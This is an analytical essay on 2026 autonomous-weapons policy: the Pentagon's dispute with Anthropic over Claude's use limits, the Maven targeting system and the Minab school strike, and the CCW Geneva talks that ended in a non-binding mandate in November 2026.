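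Pressure to loosen the rules grew in 2026. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, one of four companies with Pentagon awards of $200 million each, refused to drop its bans on using its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out this position publicly on 26 February. Officials replied that they had no plans for such surveillance and that uncrewed weapons would always remain under human oversight. But they said a supplier could not dictate how the armed forces used its product.

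Both sides therefore said they wanted people to oversee weapons, but they disagreed about who should have the power to require it. The officials had a reasonable point, since elected governments usually make such decisions. But their assurance was no more specific than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Klare thought Amodei was right not to trust the officials. His article also describes fully autonomous weapons as "self-guided combat drones", a looser phrase that would cover Ukrainian drones whose targets people have picked.

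In February and March the Pentagon retaliated against the company with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. Brandi Vincent of DefenseScoop reported in October 2026 that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials wanted the judges to reconsider a ruling that the officials said would "threaten all defense contractors".

President Trump sided with the Pentagon in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, signed on 5 June. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy, and to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. It also makes commanders personally accountable for keeping AI from censoring speech, building in ideological bias or enabling unauthorised surveillance.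 The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes, put the directive on a fixed schedule of yearly reviews for the first time. The deadline for the rewrite was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the haste. In a letter obtained by DefenseScoop (*Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops and allies as well as civilians. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to get the host country to expel US forces. Unlike Klare's legal and moral objections, these risks to US forces give military planners a selfish reason to be careful.

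The Senate Armed Services Committee had by then approved a bill with its own rules. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the Pentagon would have to record how the weapon selected targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang thought the bill's path through Congress was uncertain, partly because the House version left much more for the Pentagon to decide.

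Hegseth went further on 30 September, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. The command does not exist yet. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gave 1 October 2027 as the target date and said that the Pentagon would ask Congress for the legislation it needs. A memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), calls for the nomination of a commander by 7 January and defines the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. Remotely piloted drones could do all of that, so despite its name the command is weak evidence that the Pentagon wants machines to choose targets.

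### Maven and the school at Minab

The deadliest controversy over military AI in 2026 concerned Maven, a system that does not fire weapons. Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone video for signs of insurgents. Google left the project after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work. The system now combines many kinds of intelligence to propose targets, but it is not an autonomous weapon because people are supposed to approve or reject its proposals.

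Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. That averages one target every 86 seconds, though each may have received more attention than that, because many people work at once and may have prepared some of the targets long before. Still, someone who must approve many strikes in a day has less time to question each one.

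One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir denies there is any evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Claude's role, if any, is also unknown. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time, but Amodei told The Next Web in June that he did not know whether Claude was involved in the strike and that a human makes the final decision.

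If the press accounts are right, human approval failed at Minab because the person approving the target checked it against the same old data that had produced it. An officer with a current photograph and enough time might have seen a school, but a rule that only requires a person to approve each attack would not guarantee the photograph or the time. The CSIS paper suggests treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which could subject programs like Maven to the same kind of review as an autonomous drone.

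### How much of the forecast came true

Klare was right that armed forces would move towards more autonomy. His 2019 article mentioned drones that could carry on alone after losing contact with their controllers, and in Ukraine the loss of contact through jamming became the main reason for letting software steer. His 2026 article gives another reason, that one person cannot control a large group of drones by hand. This reason may matter most in the end, because a fibre-optic cable protects a drone's control link from jamming but does not help one person steer many drones.

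Klare's expectation of an arms race also looks sound. Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's drones throughout the war, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still reports the argument that the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. His prediction that people would eventually be "uninvolved entirely" has not come true outside a few poorly documented cases, but he set no date for it, so it still could.

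Klare was least successful in predicting which machines would matter. His article quotes a DARPA official who wanted to replace the "king" and "queen" pieces of naval warfare with "lots of 'pawns'", so he had seen the appeal of cheap weapons in large numbers. But the official was referring to a 132-foot ship, while the drones that changed land warfare cost a few hundred dollars and fit in a rucksack. Watling and Reynolds estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, and people were flying nearly all of those drones.

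Klare's concerns have also changed since 2019, when he described how drones hunting submarines could lead to nuclear war. He now says that the use of AI in nuclear command deserves "our greatest concern", because software might misjudge an attack or offer a president options that are too aggressive. His evidence is that chatbots have tended to escalate in war games, but this does not show what a president would do with such advice. The Senate committee's bill would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but would not stop it from drawing up the options.

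## The Geneva negotiations from 2014 to November 2026

Klare wanted rules for every country, and a bill in Congress can restrain only American forces. In 2019 the forum for writing such rules was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties meet in Geneva. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The convention is mostly procedural. Its bans and restrictions are in protocols, which are attached treaties that each cover one kind of weapon and bind only the states that accept them.

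### How the CCW makes a protocol

The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. At either meeting, they can ask a group of experts to discuss a weapon or, with a stronger mandate, to negotiate a protocol on it. The parties then decide whether to adopt the experts' draft, and an adopted protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. The parties give mandates and adopt drafts by consensus, so one government can block a protocol by formally objecting to either the negotiating mandate or the finished draft.

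A state that dislikes a protocol could let it pass and not join, but blocking it spares the state the embarrassment of staying out of an agreement that most others accept.

Klare cited the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently and the 1996 measure on mines and booby traps as precedents for a new protocol. The laser ban was a new protocol, but the 1996 measure amended one from 1980. The laser ban is also the more encouraging precedent, because states agreed to it before armies had come to rely on the weapon. The parties have added only one protocol since then, in 2003, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

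### Five options in 2019

The most ambitious option Klare described was a protocol banning the development, deployment and use of fully autonomous weapons. About two dozen states and Stop Killer Robots supported it. They argued that only a ban would prevent violations of international humanitarian law, and that it would make unintended escalation less likely. Opponents replied that the weapons could become intelligent enough to obey the law, so states should not hold back their development. Klare named Russia, Britain and the United States as the main states blocking the ban.

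France and Germany proposed a political declaration affirming human control over weapons and a nonbinding code of conduct. Under the proposal, people would remain responsible for what the weapons did and be able to disable any that malfunctioned, and states would test their weapons openly before deploying them. Supporters thought this was the best result available. Advocates of a ban said it would not stop the arms race or keep dangerous weapons out of service. Klare wrote that states "could be required" to carry out the tests, but a nonbinding code could not legally require them to do so.

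Klare's other strategy was to argue, based on the Martens clause, that only people have the moral capacity to justify killing. This is a reason to want a ban, but a government convinced by it would still need a treaty to establish one.

Lisa Bergstrom, a technology and security specialist in California, added two options in a letter that the Arms Control Association published in April 2019. One was a CCW protocol that restricted the weapons without banning them. The other was a ban negotiated outside the CCW, like the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. She preferred the protocol. She wrote that a total ban would be ideal, but that it might be more realistic to agree on regulations, such as a rule that a human operator must always be available to take over. She thought a declaration or an appeal to the Martens clause would be too weak to make states give up a military advantage. She also thought a treaty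 negotiated outside the CCW would probably be too strict for the countries with the most advanced programmes, and that no control would work without them.

Bergstrom was right that those countries matter most, but they can also block agreement in the CCW. Her letter was less consistent about negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. She called this probably impossible, yet she was encouraged by the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which campaigners won that way. Her example of a modest rule has also become harder to accept since 2019, because jamming can stop an operator from taking over, as it has in Ukraine.

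In his 2023 revision, Klare added action through the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, and measures countries could take on their own. He also dropped Britain from the list of states blocking a protocol.

### From expert meetings to a draft

CCW parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties and has met since 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2019, eight months after Klare's article, the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles from the Group's work. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. They are not binding, and even the states most opposed to a treaty could accept them.

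At the review conference in December 2021, many states wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but Russia and the United States were among those opposed, and the push failed. The parties instead told the Group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the General Assembly in New York. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second a year later by 166 to 3. Russia voted against both. The United States voted for the first but against a third, which passed easily in 2025. The resolutions asked for reports and consultations, so these votes are weaker evidence of support for a ban than they look. The first resolution led to the UN Secretary-General's 179-page report, *Lethal autonomous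 weapons systems* (2024).

In November 2023 the parties gave the Group a more definite task: to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it as governments commented. He later told a preparatory meeting that the Group had spent 30 days in formal session over three years (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

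Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that 42 states made a joint statement at the September 2025 session. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them CCW parties. That is just over half of the 128 parties, enough to win a vote but not to produce a consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch already thought in March that states would miss this deadline.

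### The elements text of September 2026

The Group agreed on its final report on the night of 4 September, the last day of its last session. The report includes the elements text, which lists what an instrument might contain. The Group did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by the person operating it. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record before the Group adopted the paragraph that the description depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended. On this reading, it covers a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have given it only a class of targets to choose from,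 but not if they have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

On this reading, the description doesn't cover most of Ukraine's attack drones, because a pilot picks the target. It does cover the Harpy, because the Harpy searches for types of radar and an attack can kill the radar's crew. It probably also covers the Phalanx, which can shoot down a piloted plane. Armed forces have used these weapons for decades and will not want to give them up, so a ban on everything the description covers is very unlikely.

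It is also unclear which equipment counts as part of an autonomous weapon. The draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination", while the final version refers to parts "operating together". In den Bosch said the meaning was the same. The lawyer Aurel Sari doubted this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the old wording would have excluded the station. Under the new wording, Sari argued, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could feed data into an attack. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not usually considered a weapon.

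The text calls for "control and human judgment" to ensure that people use the weapons lawfully. The draft under discussion in March had "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier word order but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate said that humans could exercise it directly or indirectly. This is much weaker than requiring a human in the loop, and a careful decision to launch a Harpy might be enough, as under the Pentagon's directive.

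In den Bosch's summary of the other elements begins by stating that international humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations. Under these elements, people must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Further measures are meant to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and to keep people responsible and accountable. Several paragraphs list things that states "must" do, but Turkey put on record that it read them as restating each state's existing duties and that the text should not become the basis of a binding treaty.

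Many delegations regretted the cuts to the text. Austria complained that a few states had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Cuba and Panama regretted the loss of the ethical considerations, and Panama also regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Mexico wanted firmer provisions on testing and on preventing bias. Brazil said the final version failed to recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit.

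Brazil also said that every earlier draft had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability. At least some of that language was removed before the final week, as Reaching Critical Will reported in January 2026 that participants had already noticed that agreed wording on all three was missing. In the final session, delegations were still arguing over "predictable" and "explainable". According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate attributed the difficulty to words having separate technical meanings. Law professor Rain Liivoja notes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026) that the Group repeatedly failed to agree on "adequately predictable".

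The word is relevant to Klare's warning about premature deployment. The surviving requirement to understand anticipated effects partly addresses the same concern, but a commander may understand well how a weapon generally behaves and still be unable to predict which truck it will hit.

### What the governments wanted

When the preparatory meeting discussed the text the following week, the states that wanted a treaty argued that discussion had gone on long enough. Austria said another mandate to deliberate would not settle the disputes left over from the last session, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Mexico and New Zealand also called for negotiations on prohibitions and regulations. France was willing to negotiate but would accept a mandate that everyone could support.

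Russia said that existing law fully covered weapons using artificial intelligence and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. It agreed that humans must control them but wanted each state to decide how. Schmitt and Thurnher make a similar argument, and Russia has a good case that existing law applies. Its case against a treaty is less persuasive, because states that each choose their own form of control can choose very different ones.

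The United States praised the elements text but argued that the experts needed more time, because they had not agreed on how existing rules apply in detail or on when a state should review a modified weapon again. The American delegate suggested a mandate of several years with more meetings, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The gaps in agreement are real, and France listed some of the same ones. But software will keep changing, so a government that wants every technical question settled first can always ask for more time. India also wanted to continue deliberating, and warned against stigmatising new technology.

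### The decision of 21 November

The review conference opened on 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

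Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relayed reports by Politico and NPR that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates carried on informally to get round the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In the last hours, some countries that wanted binding rules softened their demands because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

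Before dawn on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, with the experts reporting back in 2028. They will work by consensus, so Russia can still reject whatever the experts produce. According to Politico, the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so the result could be a treaty or a set of guidelines. The mandate has progressed slowly, from elaborating "possible measures" in 2021 to formulating "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to elaborating the instrument itself.

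Accounts of Britain's position differ. Klare stopped counting Britain among the blocking states in 2023, but two EU diplomats later told Politico that it resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. In September, Britain asked for a new mandate that would build on the elements text and "command broad support", but did not say whether the outcome should be binding. Both accounts could therefore be right, since Britain could support further work on an instrument without supporting a treaty.

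Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could take a more negative view of it, ABC News reported. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Before the conference, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

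Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, was the harshest critic. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he called the decision an "empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue elsewhere. His claim that such weapons are already "killing innocent civilians" goes beyond the published evidence. His complaint about the procedure is better supported, since most parties wanted to negotiate and could not.

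### A treaty outside the CCW

Precedents suggest that negotiating a treaty outside the CCW would be quicker. In May 1996 the CCW's amended rules on mines disappointed campaigners, and in October Canada invited willing governments to write a ban. They signed the Mine Ban Treaty 14 months later. The cluster-munitions ban took less than two years from the first conference to signature. The General Assembly can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly approved it by a vote within a week.

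The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster-munitions ban. Singapore warned in September that a binding instrument without the states that build autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also cautioned against moving the talks, because rival forums could deepen the divisions. Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive, as one would expect, since it would lose the veto it has in Geneva if the talks moved to New York.

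Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus, so a majority could start the negotiations but might not be able to finish them.

A treaty can influence countries that stay out of it. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet it used almost none for decades after 1991. But in 2024 it sent some to Ukraine, and several European countries have since withdrawn from the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than mines. Anyone who finds a mine can show it to a journalist, but a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one whose pilot chose the target, as the argument over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed. Members of a treaty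 negotiated outside the Geneva talks would struggle to prove that a rival had used a banned weapon, and might be reluctant to give up their own autonomous weapons while Russia kept developing them.
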